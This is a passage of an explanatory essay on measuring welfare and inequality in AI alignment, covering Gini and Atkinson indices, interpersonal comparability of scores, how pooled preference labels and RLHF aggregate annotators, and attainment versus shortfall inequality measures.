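Averaging ratios tends to stretch everyone's ratings. Suppose Ann's ratings differ by 0.1 on one pair of jokes and 0.4 on another, while Bob's differ by 0.4 and 0.1. Bob's gaps are 4 times and 0.25 times Ann's, which average to about 2.1. Comparing Ann's gaps to Bob's gives the same average, so this method would roughly double each person's ratings to match the other's. Squared error grows with the square of the scale, so stretching ratings by a factor of 1.8 would be enough to raise an error of 0.27 to 0.89 with no change in how well the model predicts anyone.

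The largest gap in the table supports the same conclusion. At least one person had a mean squared error of 2.19 or more, or a typical error of about 1.5, which would be remarkably large on a scale only 2 units wide.

The fall in the Gini is also hard to interpret. Multiplying everyone's error by the same number leaves the Gini unchanged, but Mehestan gives each person a different multiplier. This brings the gaps between each person's joke ratings closer to a common size, which can make people's errors more similar even if predictions don't improve for the people the model served worst. To find out whether predictions improved for anyone, researchers could convert them back to each person's original scale, or check how often the model correctly predicts which of two jokes a person rated higher.

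### The welfare judgement inside an index

An inequality index looks like a neutral description, and people who can't agree on a social welfare function might hope to agree on a Gini. But the Gini contains a welfare function of its own. For any two scores a and b, the lower one is

min(a, b) = (a + b)/2 − |a − b|/2.

Now average both sides over all pairs of people, drawn at random with replacement. The average of (a + b)/2 is the mean, μ. By the definition of the Gini, half the average gap is μG. So

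expected lower score of two people = μ(1 − G).

*A Unified Approach to Measuring Poverty and Inequality*, a World Bank handbook, calls this quantity the Sen mean, after Amartya Sen, and defines the Gini as the proportion by which it falls short of the ordinary mean. Under X, two random people both belong to A 64% of the time, in which case the lower score is 0.90. Otherwise it is 0.40, so the Sen mean is 0.64 × 0.90 + 0.36 × 0.40 = 0.72. Under Y it is 0.751. The rank-weighted rule gave the same numbers when the top share t got a weight of t². Anyone who multiplies the mean by 1 − G to get an overall score is therefore using that rule, perhaps without realizing it, and ranks Y first.

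*Efficient democratic decisions via nondeterministic proportional consensus* (2020) motivates the rule with a story in which people meet in pairs and judge society by whichever of the two is worse off. Stark, an economist who studies how to turn the Gini into a welfare function, quotes Sen's 1973 explanation that the poorer man in any pair may be "suffering from some depression on finding his income to be lower". If that depression is proportional to the difference in income, adding it up over all pairs gives the Gini. Like the survey findings on rank and income, this reasoning may not carry over to alignment scores.

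With the Atkinson index, the welfare function is explicit. Kaplow breaks the calculation into four steps, shown here for ε = 2:

| Step | Model X | Model Y |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Choose a welfare function | mean of −1/u | mean of −1/u |
| 2. Calculate welfare | −1.39 | −1.31 |
| 3. Find the equal score that would give the same welfare | 0.720 | 0.763 |
| 4. Divide by the mean and subtract from 1 | 0.100 | 0.002 |

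By step 2 we know Y is better according to the chosen function. Steps 3 and 4 add work and produce a number that can no longer rank the two models unless we put the mean back in. Kaplow concludes that anyone who measures inequality to decide what to do should report welfare directly. If readers disagree about the welfare function, an analyst can report welfare for several degrees of inequality aversion.

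He also warns against grading countries by their inequality. A country may have a low index because it helped the poor, or because it destroyed the wealth of the rich and left the poor worse off too. Ranking AI models by Gini would have the same flaw. The Montreal results show that a model can get an excellent grade while doing little better than guessing for everyone.

Kaplow allows two exceptions. An inequality index can partly correct comparisons that use only average income, though he thinks a welfare measure would do this better. Researchers may also need an index to explain something else, such as crime, and should then choose one that fits their theory. They should measure incomes at the bottom if they think poverty drives crime, or concentration at the top if they think rich targets attract it. Similarly, researchers studying why people stop using a system might learn more from the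 share of users below some score than from a Gini coefficient.

### Publishing the whole curve

Kaplow's objection is strongest against publishing a single index. A developer could instead publish several indices with the mean and the full Lorenz curve, and let readers apply their own welfare functions. The mean and the curve together contain every score in the population, without names, so readers could calculate any of the power means or rank-weighted averages themselves, and the developer would not have to choose ε or defend the Gini.

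Multiplying the Lorenz curve by the mean gives the generalized Lorenz curve, which is more useful still. It shows the total held by the lowest-scoring people instead of their share. According to *A Unified Approach to Measuring Poverty and Inequality*, a distribution whose generalized curve is higher throughout has higher welfare under every welfare function that sums the same increasing function of each person's score and counts gains for less at higher scores. Readers with very different degrees of inequality aversion would then agree that it is better. A model that scored 0.90 for A and 0.70 for B would pass this test against both X and Y.

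Neither X nor Y passes this test against the other. Their generalized curves cross at 70% of the population, where the lowest-scoring 70 people have a total of 53 points under either model. Smaller groups counted from the bottom have a higher total under Y, and larger ones have a higher total under X. Readers can see from the crossing why they may disagree about the two models, without anyone choosing a welfare function.

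Full distributions can reveal findings that averages hide. *Distributionally-Informed Recommender System Evaluation* (2023) compares two recommendation algorithms. Their relative overall performance varied across repetitions of the experiment, but one consistently narrowed the gap between male and female users without serving men worse on average. Reporting many distributions takes up a lot of space, so the paper recommends putting the main results in an article and the rest in a supplement.

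Publishing six indices lets a developer advertise the most flattering one. For example, someone promoting X over Z could truthfully say that the two have equal means and Ginis, and leave out the Atkinson index. Committing to a headline index before seeing the results would help prevent this.

The curve also doesn't show who has the lowest scores. A model that scored 0.40 for 20 members of A and 0.90 for everyone else would have the same curve as X. Readers who think groups matter, or who want to give extra weight to patients or to residents of heavily policed districts, also need the scores for each group. All these calculations assume that a score of 0.40 means the same for one person as for another, which a developer can't establish by publishing more data of the same kind.

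Even when all of this information is public, a developer who can release only one model has to choose between X and Y, but members of B can find out what they lost and dispute the choice.

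## Can scores be compared between people?

All the calculations about X and Y so far assume that a score of 0.40 represents the same amount of alignment for a member of B as for a member of A. Suppose B's scores came from a separate questionnaire, and its designers could just as well have doubled every score or set the zero point 0.10 higher. The table shows which model each rule would rank first, with the winner's result before the loser's.

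| B's scores under X and Y | Mean | Geometric mean | Minimum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.40 and 0.70, as before | X (0.800, 0.764) | X (0.765, 0.763) | Y (0.70, 0.40) |
| 0.80 and 1.40, doubled | Y (0.904, 0.880) | X (0.879, 0.877) | X (0.80, 0.78) |
| 0.30 and 0.60, lowered by 0.10 | X (0.780, 0.744) | Y (0.740, 0.722) | Y (0.60, 0.30) |

The members of B are equally well served in all three rows, and only the numbers describing them differ. Yet each rule's ranking changes in at least one row.

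### What each rule requires

The mean requires a point to be worth the same to everyone, because we rank X against Y by adding up different people's gains of 0.30 and losses of 0.12. People's scales can have different zeros, because the zero cancels out when we subtract a person's score for Y from their score for X.

The minimum requires only comparable levels, which means we have to know who is worse off than whom, but not by how much. If we replace every score u with −1/u, the minimum still ranks Y first, but the mean now ranks Y first instead of X.

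The geometric mean depends on ratios. Doubling B's scores multiplies the result by 2^0.2 for both models, so their order can't change. But each person's zero must be fixed, because lowering both of B's scores by 0.10 changes the ratio between them.

Other power means require a zero and a unit that everyone shares. Adding 1 to every score in the original example changes neither the differences between scores nor the order of who is better off than whom. But the harmonic mean, which ranked Y first, now ranks X first, with 1.773 for X and 1.763 for Y.

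| Rule | Changes that never affect the ranking |
|---|---|
| Mean | Multiplying everyone's scores by the same positive number, or adding a different constant for each person |
| Minimum | Applying the same increasing function to everyone's scores |
| Rank-weighted average | Multiplying everyone's scores by the same positive number, or adding the same constant for everyone |
| Geometric mean | Multiplying each person's scores by a different positive number |
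| Other power means | Multiplying everyone's scores by the same positive number |

The geometric mean lets each person's scores have their own unit, because rescaling one person's scores never changes the ranking. In *Social welfare orderings for ratio-scale measurable utilities*, Weymark and Tsui (1997) prove that when scores can't be negative, essentially the only continuous rules that have this property and respect unanimous improvements are those that multiply people's scores together, each raised to some power. The geometric mean still contains a judgement about people, though, because it treats a 10% gain as equally important whoever receives it.

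It also depends on finding the right zero. Nakamura and Kaneko (1979), in *The Nash Social Welfare Function*, assume an "origin" that is among the worst possible outcomes for everyone. A chatbot's refusal to answer may not qualify, because a patient may be better off with no answer than with a harmful one. If refusal were the zero, the harmful answer would give the patient a negative score. Nebel (2023), in *Strong dictatorship via ratio-scale measurable utilities*, gives a simple proof that if scores can be negative, the only rules that still meet Weymark and Tsui's conditions follow one person's scores and ignore everyone else's. Welfare scores measured against a baseline have this problem whenever a system can leave people worse off than the baseline.

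One objection to this approach is that doubled scores can mean two things. The designers may have changed the scale, or the system may serve people twice as well. A change of scale shouldn't affect a ranking, but a real improvement might be a good reason to change it. In another paper, Nebel replaces numerical utilities with the levels of well-being they represent, which makes it possible to tell the two apart. Developers would still need evidence about which one had happened.

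### Why strength of preference isn't enough

Sen (1977) observed in *On Weights and Measures* that principles for judging welfare often work by ruling out some kinds of information. The idea came from his response to an earlier result by the economist Kenneth Arrow on how to combine people's rankings into one overall ranking. Majority voting can fail to produce one. If Ann ranks three options x, y, z, Bob ranks them y, z, x, and Carol ranks them z, x, y, majorities prefer x to y, y to z, and z to x.

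Arrow proved that no method of combining people's rankings can handle every possible set of rankings, respect unanimous preferences, rank any two options using only people's rankings of those two, and avoid making one person a dictator. Roberts (2006), in *Social Choice Theory and the Informational Basis Approach*, credits Sen with the interpretation that Arrow's problem is unsolvable because it allows too little information about people's welfare.

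Sen proved that knowing how strongly each person prefers one option to another doesn't avoid Arrow's theorem unless we can compare that strength between people. Blackorby and Bossert (2004) show why in *Interpersonal comparisons of well-being*. When we compare two options, each person has only two scores. We can stretch and shift a person's scale to turn those scores into any other two in the same order. For example, B's scores of 0.40 and 0.70 could become 0 and 1,000, or 0.500 and 0.501. If all these scales are equally valid, we know only the order in which each person ranks the options, so Arrow's theorem still applies.

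According to Roberts, the rules we can use depend on which comparisons we allow. If only units are comparable, we must use a weighted sum, and treating people symmetrically makes the weights equal. If only levels are comparable and we treat people symmetrically, we must judge each option by the person at one fixed position in the ranking from worst-off to best-off. If we also require that worse-off people count at least as much as better-off ones, that position must be the lowest. Utilitarians and Rawlsians may therefore disagree partly because they think different comparisons are possible.

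Even if we can compare both the units and levels of people's scores, we have little choice in how to combine them. Suppose someone judges scores of 10 and 10 to be as good as 8 and 14. If we double every score and subtract 10, the first pair stays at 10 and 10, and the second becomes 6 and 18. This preserves all comparisons of levels and differences, so they must judge the new pairs equally good too. They can't become more averse to inequality as it grows unless they also have a fixed standard for how well off people are.

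Knowing whose gain or loss is largest is also not enough to tell whether a change raises the total. If Ann would gain more than Bob would lose, and Bob would lose more than Carol would, the total could still go up or down, depending on whether Ann's gain exceeds Bob's and Carol's losses combined. Similarly, a survey that identified who cares most about an answer would not show whether their preference outweighs everyone else's combined.

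### What preference labels record

Preference labels contain some information about how strongly people prefer one option to another, because people choose less consistently between options they value almost equally. Suppose 60 people value output a 0.1 more than output b, 40 people value b 1.0 more than a, and these numbers are comparable between people. Output b then has the higher mean value, because choosing it over a gives the 40 people 40 more points in total and the other 60 people 6 fewer.

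The labels also depend on how noisy people's choices are. In the Bradley–Terry model, we can write the chance of choosing the preferred output as 1 / (1 + e^(−λ × gap)), where gap is the difference in value between the two outputs and λ measures how consistently people choose.

| λ | Mild group chooses a | Strong group chooses b | Pooled labels for a |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 52% | 73% | 42% |
| 5 | 62% | 99% | 38% |
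| 16.1 | 83% | 100% | 50% |
| 30 | 95% | 100% | 57% |
| No noise | 100% | 100% | 60% |

Option b wins most labels when choices are noisy, but a wins when they are nearly deterministic, although nobody's preferences have changed. People who already choose b every time can't express a stronger preference by choosing it more often. At λ = 16.1, the result would be the same if the 40 people valued b 10 more than a, instead of 1.0 more.

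### How much average utility can be lost

Distortion is the best achievable average utility divided by the average the trained model achieves. In the example, if a model always gave output a and each person valued their less preferred output at 0, the average would be 0.06, compared with a best achievable average of 0.40. The distortion would be about 6.7.

*Distortion of AI Alignment* proves limits on the worst case over all possible populations. It assumes that utilities run from 0 to 1, everyone has the same λ, and the number of comparisons is unlimited. The table gives approximate results for Nash learning and direct preference optimization (DPO) when λ is large. DPO trains a model on comparisons without a separate reward model.

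| Method | No limit on drift from the starting model | Limited drift |
|---|---|---|
| Any method, with one comparison per person | At least λ/2 | At least λ/2 |
| Nash learning | λ/2 | λ/2 |
| RLHF and DPO | Between λ and λ²/4 | Can grow exponentially with λ |

At λ = 10, even the best method can deliver as little as a fifth of the achievable average, because the Bradley–Terry curve flattens as the utility gap grows. For very small gaps, each unit of utility changes the chance of being chosen by λ/4, or 2.5. A gap of 1 can raise that chance by at most 0.5, from 50% to 100%. A point of utility therefore affects the labels five times as much when the preference is very mild as when the gap is 1. In the example with 60 and 40 people, this ratio reaches 6.7 at λ = 16.1, which exactly offsets the strong group's larger stake (40 points against 6).

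Collecting more labels doesn't solve this. In the proof, a small minority values one output at 1, and the majority values every other output very slightly. The groups are sized so that every output wins half its comparisons, so the labels don't show which output has the much higher average value. If each person makes several comparisons, a method could look for patterns in their choices, but the same limit applies to RLHF and Nash learning.

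RLHF can do even worse when training has to keep the model close to its starting point. In the paper's example, most people like response 3 best and response 1 a little, while a tiny minority likes only response 2. The starting model almost never produces response 3, so training can mostly only choose between 1 and 2. But nearly all the comparisons in the training data are between one of these and 3, and 2 beats 3 slightly more often than 1 does because the minority prefers it. Response 2 therefore gets a higher reward than response 1, although its average utility is far lower. Nash learning avoids this because it looks for a policy that wins at least half of its comparisons with any other policy that stays close enough to the starting model.

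These are worst cases, and a typical population may lose much less. Distortion measures how much welfare we lose by not seeing people's utilities. Its definition assumes that those utilities are comparable between people, so we can't use it to check whether one person's 0.5 equals another's.

### Changing how the reward is fitted

The sign estimator is a different way to fit a reward model to the same pooled labels. Aouad and colleagues first show that, when a reward is a weighted sum of a response's features and the comparisons meet a simplifying assumption, the reward fitted by RLHF is proportional to a weighted average of people's preferences. Each person's weight is the variance of their choices. Someone who picks their favourite of two outputs 99% of the time has a variance of about 0.01, so their preferences get about a twenty-fifth of the weight given to someone who always chooses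 at even odds, whose variance is 0.25.

The sign estimator chooses the reward that puts the fewest labels in the wrong order, rather than the one that makes the recorded choices most probable. The chosen reward therefore matches the majority on as many pairs as possible. This gives the same order as average utility if people's utilities are symmetric around the average, meaning that for every person who likes an output more than average, another likes it less than average by the same amount.

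The example isn't symmetric. On average, people value a 0.34 less than b. The 60 people are 0.44 above that average and the other 40 are 0.66 below it. So if choices are nearly deterministic, the sign estimator follows the 60% majority and ranks a first, as RLHF does.

The sign estimator may still help when preferences are only roughly symmetric. Aouad and colleagues tested it on 200 simulated people, built from real Americans' answers to about 500 survey questions. They had GPT-4o-mini estimate how likely each simulated person was to prefer one answer over another, for 43,834 pairs of answers. RLHF disagreed with the average utility on 12% of pairs, while the sign estimator disagreed with it on 8%, even though these preferences weren't exactly symmetric. However, the researchers calculated the true utilities from the estimated probabilities, so a simulated person with more extreme probabilities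 automatically had stronger preferences. The test therefore couldn't show whether the probabilities measure strength correctly.

A developer who doesn't try to measure how strongly people prefer one response to another could still require a reward model's scores to respect people's rankings. Two standard conditions are Pareto optimality, which requires one response to score higher than another if everyone prefers it, and pairwise majority consistency, which requires it to score higher if a majority prefers it. The second condition applies only when majority preferences don't form a cycle like Ann, Bob and Carol's.

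*Axiom Satisfiability of Linear Rewards in Alignment* (Nasipuri, Ray Chowdhury and Roy, 2026) recounts a 2024 proof that the usual ways of fitting linear rewards, including Bradley–Terry, can violate both conditions. A linear reward is a weighted sum of a response's features, and it can't represent every ranking. If the only feature is length, the reward can favour longer or shorter responses, but it can't rank a medium-length one first, even if everyone likes it best. Later work found that adding more complex terms, such as squares and products of features, doesn't guarantee either condition.

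Nasipuri and colleagues measure how far a linear reward is from satisfying both conditions. They add a separate correction to each response's reward and find the smallest total correction that satisfies the conditions. If the majority preferences form a cycle, they drop some of them. A developer can't use these corrections for new responses, so a second version of the method also penalises the linear part for every comparison it gets wrong.

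They tested this version on 500 questions, each with four statements that five people had ranked. A linear Bradley–Terry reward reversed 17.5% of the majority and unanimous preferences, while their linear reward reversed 1.4%. For unanimous preferences alone, the rates were 2.2% and 0.4%. They counted errors on the same rankings they had used for fitting, and their reward had 768 features to fit 2,000 statements, so it may do less well on new statements.

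Neither majority consistency nor Pareto optimality protects a minority with strong preferences. If 60 people prefer a and 40 prefer b, majority consistency requires a higher reward for a than for b, however strongly the 40 prefer b. Pareto optimality permits either order.

### Letting a random annotator decide

Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment*, prove that RLHF on pooled labels has the same effect on everyone's expected welfare as a lottery. For each query, the lottery randomly picks one of the annotators who labelled it and follows that annotator's choice. People in the example would get option *a* 42% of the time at λ = 1, and 60% of the time with noise-free labels.

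The proof uses the point at which training stops improving the reward. If we weight each query by any feature of the responses, the model's choices at that point match the annotators' choices on average over all queries. A person's welfare is the sum of these weighted averages, each multiplied by how much the person cares about that feature, so everyone's welfare must be the same under the model's choices as under the annotators' choices. The model may still answer some individual queries differently from the lottery.

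The result depends on several assumptions:

- Everyone's utility is a weighted sum of the same features, and the reward model uses those features.
- Each query is a choice between two responses.
- The queries people ask have the same distribution as the queries used in training.
- Training reaches the best fit, and the model chooses responses with the probabilities that the fitted reward predicts.

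The last assumption rules out pushing the model further towards high rewards. Pushing further would magnify the majority's advantage, as in the earlier example of formal and casual answers, while a lottery over annotators would not.

The lottery can produce lower average utility than a coin toss that ignores everyone's preferences. In the example, with noise-free labels, the lottery gives 0.6 × 0.06 + 0.4 × 0.40 = 0.196, while tossing a coin between a and b would give 0.23. Wojtowicz and colleagues measure welfare as the improvement over such a coin toss, and prove that a fixed lottery over annotators can deliver an arbitrarily small share of the achievable improvement. This happens when a few people care intensely and nearly everyone else mildly disagrees, though the four real datasets they examined didn't generally have this pattern.

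### Why asking about strength invites exaggeration

The lottery's advantage is that annotators gain nothing by lying. An annotator's report matters only if they are drawn, and the lottery then follows it, so they should report their real favourite. Economists call such a method strategyproof. Wojtowicz and colleagues show that RLHF is also strategyproof in the limit where people's choices contain no noise, under the same assumptions about queries and features.

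Noise gives people an incentive to appear more certain than they are. At λ = 1, members of the mild group choose *a* only 52% of the time when they answer honestly. If they all chose it every time, *a*'s share of the labels would rise from 42% to 71%. The strong group could respond by always choosing *b*, and *a*'s share would fall to 60%. With no noise left in anyone's choices, the labels would no longer show that the 40 people in the strong group care more.

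Asking people directly how strong their preference is makes the problem worse. Suppose a developer adds up the gaps people report between options a and b, capping each gap at 1.0. If everyone is honest, option b wins 40 to 6. If 38 of the 60 people who prefer option a report a gap of 1.0 instead of their true 0.1, option a wins 40.2 to 40. If everyone reports the maximum, the method becomes a majority vote.

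Under rules that favour the worst off, people can benefit from a different lie, which is understating their scores for models they don't want. If the model with the highest minimum score is chosen, the members of A could get X by reporting that Y gives them 0.30 instead of 0.78. With the geometric mean, even one person could veto a model by reporting a score of 0.

To remove these incentives, Wojtowicz and colleagues have each person report only which response they prefer on each query. A model can then follow any rule in which extra votes for a response never make it less likely, such as majority voting or the lottery. But these rules don't use the strength of people's preferences, which the mean requires.

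### Does accuracy give everyone the same unit?

Developers could avoid asking people how strong their preferences are by scoring each person on how accurately a reward model predicts their choices. Accuracy has comparable units and levels across people, as long as we use it only to describe prediction. A percentage point is one correct prediction in a hundred for everyone, and a person at 70% is predicted less accurately than a person at 80%.

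Argenziano and Gilboa (2016) argue in *Weighted Utilitarianism, Edgeworth, and the Market* that the smallest difference a person notices could serve as a common unit for comparing utilities between people. For preference labels, we could use the gap between two outputs at which someone chooses the better one three times out of four.

Using noticeable differences as the unit only works if everyone chooses equally carefully. In the Bradley–Terry formula, the labels depend on λ multiplied by the gap. Someone with a gap of 0.1 and λ = 1 chooses their favourite 52% of the time, and so does someone with a gap of 1.0 and λ = 0.1. The first person hardly cares, while the second cares a lot but may be tired, hurried or reading in a second language. We can't tell them apart however many of these comparisons we collect, so both would get the same small influence. Rescaling everyone's ratings to the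 same range, as Gowaikar and colleagues did, instead requires assuming that everyone's full range represents the same amount of welfare.

The same noise limits accuracy. At λ = 1, even a perfect model of the people in the example would correctly predict only 52% of the mild group's choices and 73% of the strong group's. A developer who used the minimum would give priority to the mild group, although its members have little at stake and no model could predict them better.

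We could try to correct for this by measuring how far a model gets from random guessing towards the best possible accuracy. To estimate the best possible accuracy, researchers can ask people the same question twice. If the two answers are independent, members of the strong group will repeat their choice 61% of the time, which implies a maximum accuracy of 73%. But the mild group will repeat theirs only 50.1% of the time, which is almost indistinguishable from tossing a coin. Their maximum accuracy is only about 2.5 points above random guessing, while the standard error from 100 test comparisons is about 5 points. People may also remember their first answer, which would make them look more consistent than they are.

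Even when two people have the same maximum score, equally accurate models can benefit them unequally. Suppose Ann and Bob each make ten choices. Nine are about wording and are worth 0.1 points each, and one is about medical advice and is worth 1.0, so each person can get at most 1.9 points. Each has a model that predicts their choices with 90% accuracy and acts on its predictions. Ann's model gets one wording choice wrong, so she gets 1.8 points. Bob's model gets the medical choice wrong, so he gets 0.9.

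A difference in accuracy between groups is still a good reason to investigate. It may mean that the reward model learned less about one group, or that this group's choices are harder to predict. Researchers would also need to know how much the choices matter to the people who made them before calling it a difference in welfare.

### Ranking models with rough comparisons

We may be able to compare people roughly, even if not exactly. Roberts quotes Sen's example of the emperor Nero, whose gain from the burning of Rome was surely smaller than the total loss of all the other Romans. We can accept this without knowing exactly how Nero's gain compares with each Roman's loss.

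Sen allows people's units to differ within some limit, and ranks one option above another only if it has the higher total for every set of units within that limit. If neither option passes this test, the pair stays unranked. Roberts describes an alternative that always gives a complete ranking by guessing the missing strengths of preference. If we know only a person's ranking, we can give 0 to their worst option, 1 to the next, and so on. Adding these numbers across people gives the Borda rule, which is also how RLHF ranks responses in the simplest case. On this view, pooled labels give a guess at the utilitarian ranking based on very little information.

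Sen's method shows how much a conclusion depends on such guesses. Output b has a higher total than a unless a unit for the people who mildly prefer a is worth more than 6.7 times a unit for the others. Model X has a higher total than Y unless a point for B is worth more than 1.6 times a point for A. Someone who believes that people's units differ by at most a factor of three can therefore be sure that b has the higher total, but cannot rank X and Y.

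## Do income inequality indices suit scores with a ceiling?

Economists designed the Gini coefficient and similar indices for income, which has no upper limit. Many alignment scores do have one. For example, neither a reward model's accuracy in predicting someone's choices nor a model's win rate can exceed 100%. We can therefore report the same result as an attainment, measured up from zero, or as a shortfall, measured down from the maximum. If a model predicts 90% of a person's choices, that person has an attainment of 0.90 and a shortfall of 0.10.

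### One gap, two Ginis

On a scale from 0 to 1, each person's shortfall is 1 − u_i. Switching to shortfalls leaves the gap between any two people unchanged but changes the mean from μ to 1 − μ. The Gini is half the average gap divided by the mean, so it changes too. Economists call half the average gap the absolute Gini. For X, the absolute Gini is 0.08, so the Gini is 0.08/0.80 = 0.10 for attainments and 0.08/0.20 = 0.40 for shortfalls.

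The two versions can also rank models in opposite orders. From here on, Z refers to a new model that scores 0.98 for A and 0.90 for B. Everyone scores 0.20 higher under Z than under Y, and the gap between the groups is 0.08 under both.

| | Group A | Group B | Mean | Absolute Gini | Attainment Gini | Shortfall Gini |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model X | 0.90 | 0.40 | 0.800 | 0.080 | 0.100 | 0.40 |
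| Model Y | 0.78 | 0.70 | 0.764 | 0.013 | 0.017 | 0.05 |
| Model Z | 0.98 | 0.90 | 0.964 | 0.013 | 0.013 | 0.36 |

Y is slightly more unequal than Z when measured on attainments, but Z is more than six times as unequal as Y when measured on shortfalls. If the scores are rates of correct prediction, Z predicts A's choices correctly only 9% more often than B's, but it gets B's choices wrong five times as often as A's (10% against 2%). Y gets B's choices wrong only 1.4 times as often as A's. Members of B might care most about the errors if each one could harm a patient, and less if each one only led to a dull film recommendation.

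The choice between attainment and shortfall also affects how real data are interpreted. Among the regular users in Gowaikar and colleagues' image dataset, PickScore had a lower attainment Gini than CLIP (about 0.16 against 0.22). Its shortfall Gini, estimated in the same way, was higher (about 0.30 against 0.23), because its average error was much lower than CLIP's but varied nearly as much between users. A developer could truthfully report either that PickScore's extra training made accuracy more equal or that it made errors less equal.

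### The dispute in health economics

Health economists have argued about this problem for over twenty years, because many health measures have a best possible value. *On the measurement of relative and absolute income-related health inequality* (Clarke, Gerdtham and colleagues, 2002) compared health inequality in Sweden and Australia on the eight scales of a standard health survey. It used the concentration index, which works like the Gini but ranks people by income instead of health. Measuring ill health instead of health reversed the order of the two countries on two of the eight scales. The order stayed the same with a version of the index that doesn't divide by the mean.

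In response, *Can a single indicator measure both attainment and shortfall inequality?* (Erreygers, 2009) derived two indicators that each measure both kinds of inequality. According to *On a Family of Achievement and Shortfall Inequality Indices* (Chakravarty, Chattopadhyay and D'Ambrosio, 2015), these are the absolute Gini and the variance, adjusted for the length of the scale.

Erreygers wanted an index to have the same value for attainments and shortfalls. Lambert and Zheng (2010), in *On the Consistent Measurement of Attainment and Shortfall Inequality*, required only that an index rank populations by inequality in the same order whether it is applied to attainments or shortfalls. They proved that no relative index meets even this weaker consistency requirement. Relative indices, such as the Gini, Atkinson and generalized entropy indices, stay the same when we multiply everyone's score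 by the same number.

For example, suppose two people score 0.20 and 0.40 under one model, and 0.40 and 0.80 under another. Both scores double, so every relative inequality index has the same value for the two models. But the shortfalls from the maximum score of 1 are 0.80 and 0.60 under the first model, and 0.60 and 0.20 under the second. The larger shortfall is 1.33 times the smaller under the first model and 3 times under the second, so relative inequality in shortfalls is greater under the second model.

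An absolute index stays the same when we add the same amount to everyone's score. It can be consistent only if it treats distances above and below the mean alike, because switching from scores to shortfalls turns distances above the mean into distances below it, and vice versa. Chakravarty and colleagues derive a family of consistent indices from the gaps between pairs of people. One version raises every gap to the power r, averages the results and takes the r-th root. At r = 1 this is twice the absolute Gini, at r = 2 it is √2 times the standard deviation, and as r rises without limit it approaches the largest gap. For X, these three values are 0.16, 0.28 and 0.50. Y and Z have the same value as each other at every r.

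Consistency rules out giving special attention to inequality among the people served worst. Suppose four people score 0.1, 0.3, 0.7 and 0.9, and a developer can make one of two changes:

- Move 0.1 from the second person to the first, giving 0.2, 0.2, 0.7 and 0.9.
- Move 0.1 from the fourth person to the third, giving 0.1, 0.3, 0.8 and 0.8.

The shortfalls after the first change are 0.8, 0.8, 0.3 and 0.1, which are also the scores after the second change, and the shortfalls after the second change are the scores after the first. Many people would say that the first change reduces inequality more, because it helps the person at the bottom. An index that ranks the changes this way on attainments must rank them the opposite way on shortfalls. Lambert and Zheng explain that attainments are good and shortfalls are bad, so being more sensitive at the low end means something different for each.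 They also prove that the variance is the only consistent index that splits into inequality within groups and inequality between them.

The economist Kristof Bosmans considers consistency too demanding. He accepts that attainments and shortfalls should give the same ranking, but sees no reason to use the same index for both. *Inequality Measurement for Bounded Variables* (Permanyer, Seth and Yalonetzky, 2025) calls his alternative weak consistency. For example, a developer who publishes error rates could divide the absolute Gini by the mean accuracy (one minus the mean error). This gives 0.017 for Y and 0.013 for Z, the same as the attainment Gini.

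Bosmans's approach prevents contradictions between the two representations and lets researchers keep the familiar indices. But another developer could divide by the mean error in both cases and conclude that Z is far more unequal than Y. Kjellsson, Gerdtham and Petrie (2015), in *Lies, Damned Lies, and Health Inequality Measurements*, argue that researchers must choose among three kinds of measure (absolute, attainment-relative and shortfall-relative), each with its own value judgement.

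Public opinion doesn't settle whether to use a relative or an absolute index. *When the technical is also normative* (Contoyannis, Hurley and Walli-Attaei, 2022) describes a survey about income in which a third of respondents made choices that fit a relative index, a sixth made choices that fit an absolute one, and the rest fitted neither. Contoyannis and colleagues know of no similar evidence for health.

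The odds ratio is another way to compare two groups when scores are rates. The odds of success are u/(1 − u), so under Z they are 49 for A and 9 for B, a ratio of 5.4. The ratio is 1.5 under Y and 13.5 under X. Popham points out that the odds ratio gives the same result for attainments and shortfalls, but warns of other problems. The odds ratio is close to the ratio of the rates only when success is rare, so a reader might wrongly conclude that X is 13.5 times as accurate for A as for B, when the true figure is 2.25.

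### Inequality as a share of the maximum

A ceiling also limits how unequal scores can be. One person could receive all of a country's income, but nobody can have more than one of the 80 points under X. The most unequal way to divide 80 points among 100 people is to give 80 people one point each and the other 20 none. Half the average gap is then 0.80 × 0.20 = 0.16. In general, the absolute Gini can't exceed μ(1 − μ), so the attainment Gini can't exceed 1 − μ. X's attainment Gini of 0.10 would be low for income, but it is half the maximum for scores with a mean of 0.80.

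Permanyer and colleagues propose measuring inequality as this share of the maximum. For the Gini, the formula is

G* = absolute Gini / [μ(1 − μ)].

| | Absolute Gini | Maximum at this mean | G* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model X | 0.0800 | 0.1600 | 0.50 |
| Model Y | 0.0128 | 0.1803 | 0.07 |
| Model Z | 0.0128 | 0.0347 | 0.37 |

This is their normalised Gini for a scale from 0 to 1. If scores run from L to U, we multiply the absolute Gini by U − L and divide by (U − μ)(μ − L). The lower limit matters for measures such as agreement with survey answers, whose minimum can be above zero. If X's scores were on a scale that started at 0.20, its G* would be 0.53.

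Permanyer and colleagues also give a version for populations of a fixed size. With 100 people, scores of only 1 and 0 can't add up to Z's 96.4 points, so the most unequal possibility is 96 people at 1, one at 0.4 and three at 0. Using this as the maximum changes G* by less than 0.001 for Y and Z, and not at all for X.

G* is the sum of the attainment Gini and the shortfall Gini, so it is the same whether scores are expressed as attainments or shortfalls. For X, it is 0.10 + 0.40 = 0.50. Contoyannis and colleagues describe the same relationship for the Wagstaff index, which adjusts the concentration index in the same way. When scores are near the ceiling, G* is close to a pure shortfall measure because the shortfall Gini makes up most of the sum. For Z, it contributes 0.36 of the 0.37.

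Other indices can be normalised too, but the results aren't interchangeable. The normalised standard deviation is the standard deviation divided by √[μ(1 − μ)]. It is 0.50 for X, 0.08 for Y and 0.17 for Z, so it ranks the models in the same order as G*, but Z's value is less than half its G*. Permanyer and colleagues report that no Atkinson index has a consistent normalised version, and that the squared coefficient of variation is the only generalized entropy index that does. Researchers who want an index that is most sensitive to low scores therefore can't get consistency by normalising either.

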